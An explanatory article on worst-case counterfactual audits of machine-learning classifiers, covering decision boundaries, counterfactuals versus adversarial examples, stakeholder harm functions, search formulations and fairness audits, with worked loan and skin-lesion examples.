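# Worst-case counterfactuals as a way to audit machine-learning classifiers

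## What a worst-case counterfactual audit is

A worst-case counterfactual audit tests a machine-learning classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a set of classes. The auditor takes a real input, such as a loan application or a photograph of a mole, and searches for the small change that does the most harm to a stated goal, such as catching cancers or treating men and women alike. The changed input is the worst-case counterfactual. The auditor can then use what a collection of these shows to write a rule about which inputs the system should decline to handle. The method seems to have no founding paper. The search comes from research on explaining automated decisions and on fooling classifiers, and the rule comes from older work on classifiers with a "reject option".

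### Scores, thresholds and boundaries

Most classifiers compute a score from the input and compare it with a threshold. Suppose a lender scores applicants by subtracting half their debt from their annual income, both in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 scores 25, so the lender turns her down. On a chart of income against debt, the applicants who score exactly 40 form a straight line, with approvals on one side and refusals on the other. That line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. Real classifiers learn much more complicated formulas from past examples. An image model takes thousands of pixels as inputs, so nobody can draw its boundary, and much of that boundary runs through regions where the developer had no examples.

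Developers ordinarily judge a classifier on a held-out test set, meaning examples with known answers that they kept out of training. The aim of this kind of learning, as Freiesleben (2022) explains in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, is a low expected prediction error, and the test set estimates it with an average:

(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the classifier, the xᵢ are the n test inputs, the yᵢ are their correct answers, and L is a loss, a number for how bad each output is. The worst-case audit replaces the average with a maximum. For a single input x, the auditor looks for the largest value of

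h(x′, f(x′)) over all x′ in A(x)

where h is the harm function, a formula that scores how badly an output serves the stakeholder's goal, and A(x) is the allowed set, the changed versions of x that the auditor accepts as possible and relevant.

A classifier can have a low error rate on a test set and still fail badly in the worst case. If a skin-lesion classifier gets 980 of 1,000 test photographs right, its error rate is 2%. A slightly darker exposure might turn half of its correct melanoma calls into all-clears, but the error rate wouldn't reflect this if every test photograph had the usual exposure. The worst-case figure doesn't measure how often such a failure will occur in a clinic, which the hospital also needs to know.

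### Who does the auditing

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, define AI auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system against criteria fixed beforehand. They classify auditors by their relation to the audited organization. Internal auditors work for it, external auditors are independent but paid by it, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists or non-profits, have no contract with it. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, for instance, requires an independent auditor to check automated hiring tools for disparate impact before first use and every year after.

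The relation tends to determine what the auditor can see. A developer can use the model's internal gradients, which show how the score responds to a tiny change in each input, to move directly towards the boundary. An outsider may have only black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should get at least this access, partly because the evidence is clearly attributable to the system and the same test still works after the developer changes the model. They concede that black-box tests cannot establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

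In their terms, a worst-case search is a prospective audit because it tests the system on cases that have not yet arisen, whereas a review of last year's loan decisions would be retrospective.

### The counterfactual

The machine-learning use of the word "counterfactual" goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted to give people a usable account of an automated decision without exposing the model. Their running example is an applicant who was denied a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. (The toy lender above gives the same result, because £45,000 less half of the £10,000 debt scores exactly 40.) In their definition, a counterfactual changes some variables and holds all the others constant, which produces a different score. Ideally the changes are as small as possible. They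 call the result the "closest possible world", a notion with a long history in David Lewis's philosophy.

Finding the closest counterfactual requires a distance, a measure of how large a change is, and the choice of distance can affect which counterfactual is closest. The rejected applicant could reach 40 by earning £15,000 more, or by clearing her £10,000 debt and earning £10,000 more. If the auditor adds up the pounds, the £15,000 raise is the smaller change. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the variable's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people. If that figure is £5,000 for income and £20,000 for debt, the raise has a distance of 15/5 = 3 and the combination has a distance of 10/5 + 10/20 = 2.5, so the combination becomes the closest counterfactual even though the classifier is the same.

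To find such points in a real model, they hold the model fixed and adjust the input so as to minimize

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the target score y′, and the second penalizes distance from the original. The search raises the weight λ until the result is close enough to the target. It can get stuck at a poor solution, so it restarts from several random points and keeps the best result.

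Unlike a causal counterfactual, a worst-case counterfactual requires no knowledge of how the world works. A causal claim about a loan applicant getting a raise would have to cover everything the raise brings with it. Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines an applicant who takes five years to earn the extra salary and is then too old for the loan. Some counterfactuals describe people who could not exist. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, give the example of medical advice to gain weight while lowering body mass index. The narrower, non-causal sense is often enough for an auditor, who is testing how the classifier responds to an input. But somebody has to exclude impossible people from the set of allowed inputs, because the formula doesn't rule them out.

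A counterfactual can show that a classifier's decision depends on race, but it can't rule that out. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, using data known to produce bias against Black students. They then looked for changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. When they restricted race to its two recorded values, the changes for every Black student they listed included changing race to white, which shows that the network's predictions for those students depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect, because it can omit other things the decision depends on. Wachter and colleagues thought large-scale statistics were better than individual explanations for uncovering systematic bias, which is a reason not to base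 a fairness audit on counterfactuals alone.

### The adversarial example

Security researchers had been making something very similar for some years, usually images altered too faintly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Wachter and colleagues wrote that such a perturbation is essentially "a counterfactual by a different name".

Freiesleben disagrees, arguing that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are not the same thing. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would still have counterfactuals, because altering a 3 until it really is a 9 would change the output to 9. But it would have no adversarial examples, because nobody could fool it. He defines a counterfactual to x as the nearest input that gets a different output from x, whether or not that output is correct. An adversarial input only has to lie within some chosen distance of x, but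 its new output must be wrong.

His loan example shows the difference. A bank's model has picked up a correlation between owning pets and repaying debts. A rejected applicant adds two fictional pets to the form and gets the loan, which changes the model's prediction without changing her creditworthiness. If she had instead earned more and paid off a loan, both might have changed, and the bank would have no reason to object.

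In his later dissertation, Freiesleben defines an adversarial example more compactly, as one that alters the prediction but not the underlying target. For a two-class model, this agrees with the original definition only if the classifier's first prediction was correct. Suppose the bank wrongly refused an applicant, and adding two invented pets to the form changes the output to "approve". The changed form meets the compact definition but not the original one, because the new prediction is correct. An auditor will probably want to record the case anyway, since the number of pets still affects the model's decision.

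Researchers still use the terms "counterfactual" and "adversarial example" loosely. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) summarize Freiesleben as making adversarial examples a subset of counterfactuals, but his article resists that conclusion because an adversarial example need not be the nearest counterfactual. In their own training method, they take counterfactuals from before the search has converged and use them as adversarial examples.

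An audit needs the correct label for the changed input, but no one has recorded it because the input is invented. Auditors therefore usually search only among label-preserving changes, which are meant to leave the correct answer as it was, and then have people check that they do. *Trustworthy Actionable Perturbations*, by Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon, addresses the same problem for applicants, where a recommended change may reverse the decision without improving the true odds of a good outcome.

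Researchers disagree about why models with excellent test scores have adversarial examples. One explanation that Freiesleben reviews is that these examples lie in regions so improbable that neither training nor test data contain any. Another is that models rely on patterns that do predict the answer in the data but that people do not use. If either explanation is right, a larger test set from the same source would be slow to expose the problem.

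### How the two lines of research met

By 2019 people were using counterfactuals to look for faults as well as to explain decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, a paper for a workshop on AI safety, Sokol and Flach (2019) trained a decision tree on a public set of German credit records. Because they could read the tree's rules, they could list every counterfactual for a given applicant. Some of these suggested faults in the tree. One rejected applicant would have got the loan if they had more than £100 in savings, but also if they had no savings account or its status was unknown. Another had asked for £836 and would have succeeded by asking for £663 or less, or for anything between £883 and £1,285. A third would have had a different outcome if she had been a man.

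None of these would have shown up in an accuracy figure. Sokol and Flach also saw that the savings finding, which alerts the lender to a flaw, could help someone game the model. They wrote of a "fine line" between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. Tools that used a single counterfactual search to measure both robustness and fairness appeared around the same time.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derived conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and bounded how much their solutions can differ otherwise. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, produce explanatory images with something like an adversarial attack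 on a compressed representation of the picture. They do this because the standard search on raw pixels tends to produce adversarial changes that viewers can't see, which explain nothing to them. *Statistical Inference for Model Responsiveness Audits* proposes a related black-box test of how predictions respond when people change their inputs within stated constraints.

### The four steps

An audit of this kind has four steps: state the goal, search for the harmful change, interpret the results, and decide what to refuse. Each step has its own literature. No published study appears to have applied all four to one classifier and measured whether its users ended up better off.

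An auditor states the goal before computing anything, and different people have different goals. In Freiesleben's example of a model that predicts strokes, a physician wants to know which features led to a prediction she disagrees with, an insurer wants a model that customers cannot game, and a patient wants advice that lowers the risk. A worst case for the insurer may not matter to the patient. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that the scope of an audit define the claim under test, the types of disturbance, the failures that count and the justified exclusions, and that auditors involve the people exposed to those failures.

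The auditor can then either fix how large a change may be and search for the most harm, or fix an amount of harm and search for the smallest change that causes it. Either way she has to decide how realistic the changed inputs must be, and the sources disagree about this. Wachter and colleagues hold that coming from a possible world matters at least as much as being close to the original. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues tested their method on brain-scan and skin-lesion classifiers in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026). They argue, in effect, that an audit doesn't require clinically plausible images, because it concerns the classifier and not the disease. If a small change flips "healthy" to "diseased", they want to see it even if it has no medical meaning. That seems right for finding out what a model responds to, but less convincing for predicting what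 will go wrong in a clinic, where an impossible image would appear only if someone forged it.

Interpreting counterfactuals is slower than finding them. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh point out that a counterfactual gives information about the decision boundary, not the direct reason for a decision. The auditor has to judge whether the correct answer stayed the same, and whether a hundred findings are separate oddities or the result of one defect, such as the strange treatment of small savings. There is little standard guidance for this. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), the field has no clear guidelines for choosing a measure of a counterfactual's quality, beyond checking that the decision changed.

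The developer can repair some of the defects. For the rest, the system can refuse to classify an input and leave it to a person or a further test. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system classifies. If a clinic's classifier passes 100 of every 1,000 photographs to a dermatologist, its coverage is 90%. A system that refuses every input makes no errors, so an error rate calculated after refusals means little unless the coverage is reported too.

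## Turning stakeholders' goals into something a search can maximize

A search can maximize a goal like "catch cancers" only after the auditor expresses it as a number. To do that, the auditor has to ask stakeholders who could be hurt and how, then turn their answers into a formula. The auditor also has to decide which changes to the input to allow. These choices largely determine what the audit can find.

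### Asking people how the system could fail them

The Ethical Matrix is a grid for collecting stakeholders' goals. In *Dealing with High Impact AI*, O'Neil (2023) describes how her auditing firm, ORCAA, builds one in three steps. The auditor first defines a use case by specifying where the system runs, who uses it on whom, and for what decisions. She then asks each group of stakeholders how the system could succeed or fail for them. Finally, she checks which concerns are real, measures how big they are, and decides which need a response first.

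Stakeholders form the rows of the grid and concerns form the columns. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, which traces the idea to the bioethicist Ben Mepham, gives the example of a payments company that blocks transactions its algorithm flags as suspicious and freezes the customer's account. Wrongly flagging a transaction is a major problem for the customer and a moderate worry for the company. Undetected fraud harms the company, but honest customers are indifferent to it. The auditor marks a cell red if a stakeholder could suffer grave harm or the algorithm would break a hard constraint, such as a law against discrimination. Yellow marks lesser worries and green marks none.

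An auditor should adjust these grades before using them in a worst-case search. ORCAA grades a risk by how likely it is, how many people it would hurt and how badly, but a worst-case search is designed to ignore likelihood. If the grades go straight into the harm function, a rare catastrophe may get a low score and the search will miss it. It makes more sense to take only "how badly" from the matrix, and to consider likelihood when deciding which changes to allow. ORCAA also recommends that people trying to make a language model misbehave test at least the risk in every red cell. One search per red cell seems a reasonable minimum here too.

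A single row can hold several harms. *ECHO* (2025), a participatory method for anticipating harms, sorts them by stakeholder and type of bias. For applicants affected by bias in how a system was evaluated, lost opportunity came up 13 times out of 18, financial loss 8 times, and damage to health or wellbeing 7 times. These counts reflect which harms come to mind and may have little to do with their severity.

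*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* draws 44 requirements from a review of 74 studies and a survey of 128 researchers and practitioners. The requirements give priority to the groups most exposed to failures, along with people who know the field or have authority over the decision. They also call for domain experts to join while the team is still choosing its tests and the results it will accept. About 81% of the survey's ratings were favorable. But the researchers recruited respondents through GitHub and LinkedIn for their experience with AI, so the survey doesn't show whether rejected applicants or misdiagnosed patients would find the process adequate. Nobody has yet evaluated how well the requirements work in real audits.

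### From a concern to a measurement

A red cell must still be turned into a formula before a search can maximize it. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues at Delft University of Technology work through the next step in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022). They break eleven values, such as privacy, performance and fairness, into criteria. For each criterion, they list "manifestations", which are observable signs that a system meets it.

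One criterion for performance is that predictions are correct, and its manifestations include the false positive and false negative rates. One criterion for fairness is equalized odds, which requires each of these rates to be the same in every group. Its manifestations are the same two rates, calculated for each group.

Some manifestations are numbers, but others are practices, such as obscuring personal data, or documents, such as a written declaration of consent. Only numbers can go into a harm function. Yurrita and colleagues imagine a team that is automating life insurance applications. An auditor could search for small changes to a medical history that wrongly turn an acceptance into a refusal, but the search couldn't show whether the applicants had agreed to the use of their medical records. The auditor should list the concerns that the search leaves out, because otherwise a stakeholder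 may assume that a good result covers them.

Yurrita and colleagues point out that a system could have equal error rates across groups and still be unfair because the rates are too high for everyone. They don't say what error rate would be acceptable, and they note that their framework needs testing in different contexts. The limits have to come from elsewhere, often law or custom. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb that the lowest group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that Colorado's draft rules for life insurers require further tests if approval rates differ between races by more than five percentage points and the difference is statistically significant.

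### Scoring one output

For a two-class classifier, the harm function h can be a small table of penalties. A correct answer might get 0, a false alarm 1 and a missed cancer 10.

The weight of 10 is hard to justify. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) asks whether missing a malignant tumor is 10, 100 or 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, then uses weights that merely seem plausible. Evaluators can also set the weights by rule. *HALF* (2025), a fairness test for language models, sorts applications into bands of harm using criteria such as whether anyone could reverse the harm and how quickly it would follow.

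Another approach is to ask people to choose between pairs of options and work out the weights from their choices. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) uses this method to infer the weight of each type of error, the weight of unfairness, and the trade-off between them. In the cancer example, a patient who would accept ten false alarms to avoid one missed cancer, but not eleven, considers a missed cancer about ten times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital manager who pays for the biopsies might accept only four false alarms.

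The harm function has to specify whose harm it counts. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018), the costs are potential harms to whoever deploys the model. That would be a natural choice for the payments company's security team. This definition would give full weight to a missed fraud but count a frozen account only as lost business, even if the freeze made it hard for the customer to pay rent.

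### The allowed set and the distance

The allowed set A(x) depends on the purpose, according to *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou, 2025). A rejected loan applicant who wants advice needs realistic changes that she can make. Someone looking for bias also needs counterfactuals that describe realistic people, but must allow changes that nobody can make, such as a different gender. If an applicant would get the loan with $10,000 more income, or with $1,000 more and a different gender, the difference suggests bias. A security engineer may want neither restriction, since an attacker can leave fields blank or enter nonsense. A clinic worried about ordinary accidents should probably limit the set to inputs that its cameras and staff can produce.

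The scaled sum in the loan example is one of several ways to define the distance d. *P²CE* (2026), a method for explaining decisions on tabular data, uses the average change across the numerical features, the largest change to any one of them, and the number of features changed.

Distance can also be a poor measure of how hard a change is to make. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) think there is no good way to say whether a fraudster who moves from an Android phone to an iPhone has made a small change or a large one, and that the auditor should instead ask how much the change costs the fraudster. Costs can depend on direction, so that raising a figure costs less than lowering it, and they can add up as the attacker changes more features. A defender seldom knows an attacker's costs exactly, but a lower bound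 is enough, because a system that withstands an attack at one cost also withstands it at a higher cost.

### Three ways to pose the search

With h, A(x) and d in place, the auditor can pose the search in three ways. In each, x′ has to belong to A(x).

Smallest harmful change: minimize d(x, x′), subject to h(x′, f(x′)) ≥ L

Fixed budget: maximize h(x′, f(x′)), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Penalty: maximize h(x′, f(x′)) − λ·d(x, x′)

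L is the least harm that counts as a failure, ε is the largest change the auditor will consider, and λ is the price she puts on each unit of change. (In the formula of Wachter and colleagues, λ multiplied the other term, so raising it had the opposite effect.)

The three can give different answers. Suppose an auditor searches a clinic's photographs of moles and finds two changes that each cause a classification error. Change A, to a photograph of a harmless mole, has size 0.3 and causes a false alarm, with a harm of 1. Change B, to a photograph of a melanoma, has size 0.5 and causes a missed cancer, with a harm of 10. The changes start from different photographs because one mole can't produce both errors if the correct answer stays the same.

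If any error counts as a failure, so that L is 1, the smallest-change search returns change A, the false alarm. An ordinary counterfactual search would do the same, since it stops at the nearest change of output. The auditor would report change A and might never learn of the missed cancer. Raising L to 2 rules out change A, so the search returns change B, the missed cancer. A search that maximizes harm within a budget of 0.6 can reach both changes and returns B because it does more harm. With a budget of 0.4, it would return A.

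Under the penalty, change A scores 1 − 0.3λ and change B scores 10 − 0.5λ, so B scores higher until λ reaches 9/0.2 = 45. If the auditor had thought a missed cancer 100 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold would have been 495. The choice of λ therefore depends on the disputed judgment of how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

But the auditor will usually allow the unchanged photographs as well, and if the classifier gets them right, they score 0 for any λ. Change B scores below 0 once λ exceeds 20. Change A scores below 0 once λ exceeds about 3.3, when B is still well ahead. So the search returns B for λ up to 20 and "no change" after that, and never returns A. Kireev and colleagues build a similar cutoff into their model of a fraudster, who discards any attack whose gain minus cost falls below a chosen margin. That is reasonable for someone seeking a profit, but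 an auditor who set λ too high could mistake the empty result for a sign of safety.

A single penalty weight λ is unlikely to suit a whole audit. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) cites evidence that the best weight in searches for adversarial examples varies by orders of magnitude between inputs and between models.

The fixed budget is easier to explain, especially if the limit has a physical meaning, such as the range of exposures that a clinic's cameras produce. It is the usual choice in security research, where testers report the share of inputs that a model still gets right within the budget. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, think this figure is often a bad measure of robustness. With a budget of 0.6, a photograph that the model first misclassifies at a distance of 0.61 counts as a pass, and so does one that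 it first misclassifies at 6. The smallest-change search would distinguish the two by measuring each photograph's distance to failure.

It is also harder to carry out because the search has to find a failure and then make the change as small as possible, as *AttackBench* (2024) explains in its comparison of attacks. In an audit for missed cancers, the extra work is probably worthwhile, provided L is high enough to exclude false alarms.

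### Keeping the whole trade-off

The auditor can also avoid choosing L, ε or λ in advance by running a multi-objective search, which treats harm and size as separate goals. The search returns the Pareto-optimal changes, meaning those for which no other change is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. Plotting harm against size for these changes gives a trade-off curve.

In the mole example, "no change", change A and change B all stay on the curve. A change of size 0.6 with a harm of 5 would not, because B is smaller and does more harm. Change A is on the curve even though no value of λ selects it, because a weighted score can't pick out a point that sits in a dip. On a chart of harm against size, the straight line from "no change" to B passes through a harm of 6 at size 0.3, where A has a harm of only 1.

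Searches of this kind often include more than two goals. Dandl and colleagues' 2020 method has four, including plausibility. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes that method as measuring plausibility by the distance from the changed input to the nearest training examples. *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022) audits image models with a search that trades off how realistic the picture looks, how much it has been altered, and how far the output moves.

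Adding goals tends to lengthen the list, because a candidate stays on it if it does well on any goal. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm* ranks the goals instead. The search compares candidates on the most important goal first and uses the next one only to break near-ties. Stakeholders may find it easier to agree on an order than on exact weights. However, a modest gain on the first goal can outweigh an enormous loss on the second.

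### Inputs without a correct answer

All of these searches require h to distinguish a missed cancer from a correct all-clear, but no biopsy can establish the diagnosis for an altered photograph. The auditor therefore needs a substitute for that diagnosis.

She can restrict A(x) to label-preserving changes, such as a slightly darker exposure, and carry over the biopsy result from the original. This takes little enough computation to use at every step of a search. It goes wrong if a change that the program measures as small is actually large, for instance if the darkening hides the edge of the mole. It also misses failures in which the correct answer should change but the classifier's output doesn't. For example, a search limited to label-preserving changes would never consider an edit that gave a harmless mole the ragged border of a melanoma, even if the output stayed "benign".

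The auditor can instead take the correct answer from a reference model, a second classifier that she has reason to trust. She then counts any disagreement between the two classifiers as harm, as in the maximum-deviation method. The reference has to be better than the classifier under test, or at least make mistakes on different inputs. If both models learned from the same photographs, they may share a mistake, and the search will miss it. The search may also return inputs on which the reference, rather than the classifier under test, is wrong.

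Expert judgment is the most convincing substitute for ground truth, but it is also the slowest. A search may require judging thousands of outputs, and no dermatologist, for example, will label that many altered photographs. It is more practical to rely on label-preserving changes or a reference model during the search, then show experts a shortlist.

Some goals can be defined without reference to an input's true class. Kireev and colleagues drop the requirement that a changed input keep its true class. They regard any feasible change as a valid threat if it gets the fraudster what he wants within his budget. The harm function can then measure the money lost.

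### Goals that belong to groups

Group fairness compares rates over many cases, so it cannot be computed for a single input. If a lender refuses one woman, for example, nobody can tell from that refusal whether the lender refuses women more often than men.

An auditor can still score a related property by changing the recorded gender, leaving everything else alone, and setting h to 1 if the decision changes. Yurrita and colleagues list a similar requirement under individual fairness. But a classifier that never receives gender as an input always passes this test, and it may still reject more creditworthy women than creditworthy men because it penalizes career breaks.

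To search for group unfairness, the auditor has to vary the population. Bhanot, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Auditing of Machine Learning Models under Compound Shift*, built an "Adversarial Auditor" that does this. It divides real test records, whose true outcomes are already known, into four groups according to outcome and a protected attribute, such as race. It then draws a sample with chosen proportions of each group, runs the classifier on it, and calculates two scores. One is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes. The other measures departures from equalized odds, with 0 as the ideal. Bayesian optimization chooses the next proportions to try, using the results so far to predict which might give more extreme scores. The program runs 81 trials.

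One test searched for the conditions in which a classifier did worst. The classifier predicts whether a patient will die within 30 days of entering intensive care, and the test used records of Black and white patients from the MIMIC-III hospital database. In one of the worst conditions found, balanced accuracy was 0.5365, when guessing would give 0.5, and the equalized-odds score was 0.3893. Two of the three optimization algorithms found more extreme conditions than 81 random trials or an evenly spaced grid of 81, and the third did about as well as these simpler methods. A second test, on income data, searched for the conditions in which a classifier did best, and one of the three algorithms did slightly worse than random trials.

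Balanced accuracy is easier to interpret than the equalized-odds score. It pools the races, so it should fall when the sample contains more of the patients whom the classifier handles badly. Equalized odds compares error rates among patients who share both a race and an outcome, and drawing more or fewer of those patients at random shouldn't change their error rate, except by chance. Much of the variation in this score may therefore be sampling noise, which a search for extremes will tend to pick out, particularly when one of the groups is small. The auditor could test this by drawing fresh samples with the same proportions and seeing how much of the 0.3893 remained. The four proportions that Bhanot and colleagues print for this case add up to about 1.47, so they are presumably relative weights.

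### Who chooses

Stakeholders can agree on the facts and still want different harm functions. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people without a background in AI chose fairness measures for a credit-rating system. They chose differently for good reasons, and no measure was the overall favorite. When they negotiated in three teams of six, they typically compromised by combining several measures.

An auditor can often put off that compromise by running a separate search for each stakeholder. In the payments example, the customers' search would look for the smallest change that freezes an honest account, and the company's for the smallest change that lets a fraud through. Adding the two harms together would hide which of them had produced a high score. The parties will still have to weigh one harm against the other when they decide what to do about the findings, but by then they can see actual cases.

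Separate searches don't help if everyone has accepted the wrong goal. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, discuss an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care by predicting their future health costs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Using a closer measure of need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who defined harm as an error in predicted cost could have found the model nearly flawless even though it sent too little help to Black patients. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to record who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered, and they want affected communities to have a say before the system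 goes into use.

The choice of allowed set, A(x), deserves the same scrutiny, because adding changes to it can raise the maximum harm but never lower it. A developer who wants the classifier to pass can exclude dark photographs as unrealistic, while a critic who wants it to fail can allow photographs too dark for any dermatologist to read. Both can do this and still report their search results honestly. *Actionable Meta-Requirements* asks for disclosure of who selected and funds the auditor, and whether the auditor helped build the system. It would also help to fix A(x), h and the limits before the search begins, and to publish the reasons for each exclusion.

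Colorado's rules for insurers show how different bodies can share these decisions. The state legislature specified the protected groups. The Division of Insurance chose to start with race and ethnicity in underwriting, where an insurer decides whom to cover and at what price. After talking to stakeholders, it proposed that insurers could account for differences in age, gender, tobacco use and the type and size of policy before comparing races. MIT Sloan Management Review treats such choices as matters of ethics and policy, and leaves it to life insurance experts, not data scientists, to decide what makes two applicants similar.

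## Finding the smallest harmful change in tables and text

If a classifier is simple enough, an auditor can find the smallest harmful change by hand. Suppose a lender uses

sign(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5)

where x₁ is an applicant's savings and x₂ is her income, both in units of £20,000. The lender approves anyone whose score, the expression in brackets, is zero or more. An applicant with £20,000 in savings and an income of £30,000 sits at the point (1, 1.5). Her score is 3 + 6 − 5 = 4, so she gets the loan. Assume that she would repay it even if her finances got somewhat worse, so that the harm function counts any rejection as a harm. How small a change would make the lender reject her?

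### Solving it by hand

The decision boundary is the line where the score is zero, and the shortest route to it runs at right angles to the line. Its length is the score divided by the length of the weight vector: 4/√(3² + 4²) = 4/5 = 0.8. To find where the route ends, the auditor subtracts 4/25 of each weight from the matching feature, which gives (1 − 0.48, 1.5 − 0.64) = (0.52, 0.86). That is £10,400 in savings and an income of £17,200. Any further step in the same direction gets her rejected. (The two reductions are in the ratio 3:4, like the weights, so a counterfactual can give away information about the model.)

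If only her income may change, it has to fall by 4/4 = 1, or £20,000. If only her savings may change, they have to fall by 4/3 = 1.33, leaving her with about −£6,700. If savings can't go below zero, no change to her savings alone is enough, because she still scores 1 with no savings.

The answer also depends on the distance:

| Distance | Smallest change | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | savings −0.48, income −0.64 | 0.80 |
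| Sum of the changes | income −1 | 1.00 |
| Largest single change | savings −0.57, income −0.57 | 0.57 |
| Sum, after dividing savings by 2 and income by 0.5 | savings −1.33 | 0.67 |

The last row uses the kind of scaling that Wachter and colleagues recommend, for a population in which savings vary a lot and incomes don't. This row allows negative savings. If the auditor forbids them, the smallest change under that scaling is to reduce the savings to zero and cut the income by £5,000.

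### Following the gradient

For this lender, the gradient (the score's sensitivity to each feature) is (3, 4) everywhere, so the auditor can reach the boundary in one step. In a neural network, the gradient differs from point to point, so the auditor takes a small step, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

Suppose the auditor applies Wachter and colleagues' formula to this lender, with a target score of zero and, for simplicity, the squared straight-line distance. The formula uses λ to weight the gap between the new score and the target. The search returns a point with a score of 4/(1 + 25λ), which is 1.14 when λ is 0.1, 0.15 when λ is 1, and 0.016 when λ is 10. The applicant gets closer to rejection as λ grows but never reaches it, because the formula also penalizes distance and its minimum always falls short of the target. It therefore makes sense to set the target slightly past the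 boundary. With a target of −0.1, any λ above 1.6 produces a rejection.

An outside auditor without access to the gradient can estimate it by nudging one feature at a time and resubmitting the application, which takes at least one query per feature per step. This only works if the system returns its score. If it returns only "approve" or "reject", most nudges leave the decision unchanged, and the auditor learns little about which direction to move the features.

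The method also fails on decision trees, because their scores are flat except for sudden jumps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Categorical features are another problem, since there is nothing halfway between renting a home and owning one. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019) point out in *CERTIFAI* that the optimization of Wachter and colleagues can't handle these features and has to try their values by brute force. This is manageable for one feature with two values, but the number of combinations grows quickly with more features.

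### Integer programming

Spangher and Ustun (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, avoid these problems by replacing continuous movement with a list of options. They ask whether a rejected applicant could do anything to get approved, which they call recourse. For each feature, the auditor lists the permitted changes and the cost of each. An immutable feature, such as age, has only one option, which is to stay the same. A solver then picks one option per feature so as to minimize

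total cost, subject to Σ wⱼaⱼ ≥ −s(x)

where wⱼ is the classifier's weight on feature j, aⱼ is the chosen change to it, and s(x) is the applicant's current score, which is negative. In other words, the changes have to add at least as many points as she is short. The auditor can add further rules, for example that education may rise but not fall, or that at most two features may change. This is an integer program, an optimization problem whose choices are whole numbers (here, yes or no to each option). The solver either returns the cheapest combination on the list or proves that no combination works.

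An auditor looking for harm can reverse the constraint. For the approved applicant at (1, 1.5), the changes have to remove more than 4 points. If the list allows steps of 0.25 and the solver minimizes the sum of the changes, the smallest total change that gets her rejected is 1.25, although on a continuous scale anything just over 1 would be enough. With steps of 0.01, the answer is 1.01. Spangher and Ustun consider this rounding the method's main shortcoming and recommend a fine grid. If her income is fixed and her savings can't go below zero, the solver reports that there is no solution, which proves that nothing on the list would get her rejected.

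Spangher and Ustun tried their method on records of 30,000 credit card customers. They trained a series of classifiers to predict default, changing only the strength of a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. They let spending, payments and education change, but held age, marital status and credit history fixed. For each rejected customer, they looked for the smallest change that would lead to approval, measuring a change by its largest shift in any one feature, in percentiles of the population. Strengthening the penalty barely affected the test error. But while every rejected customer had some way to get approved under the classifiers with small penalties, some had none under those with large penalties. Among customers who still had a way, the median change needed rose from 20 to 39 percentiles. A lender who looked only at test error could have picked any of these classifiers without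 noticing the difference.

For one rejected customer, the method took no more than a second to list five routes to approval, such as raising the latest payment from $0 to $790. But the auditor needs the classifier's weights, and the classifier has to be linear or able to be rewritten as linear, such as a set of rules.

### Evolving a counterfactual

CERTIFAI works on any classifier and needs only black-box access. It uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by a process loosely modelled on natural selection. It starts with random points that the classifier labels differently from the original input, then favors those closest to that input. It changes some of the selected points at random (mutation) and swaps feature values between others (crossover). It then discards any that now get the same label as the original input, and repeats the process.

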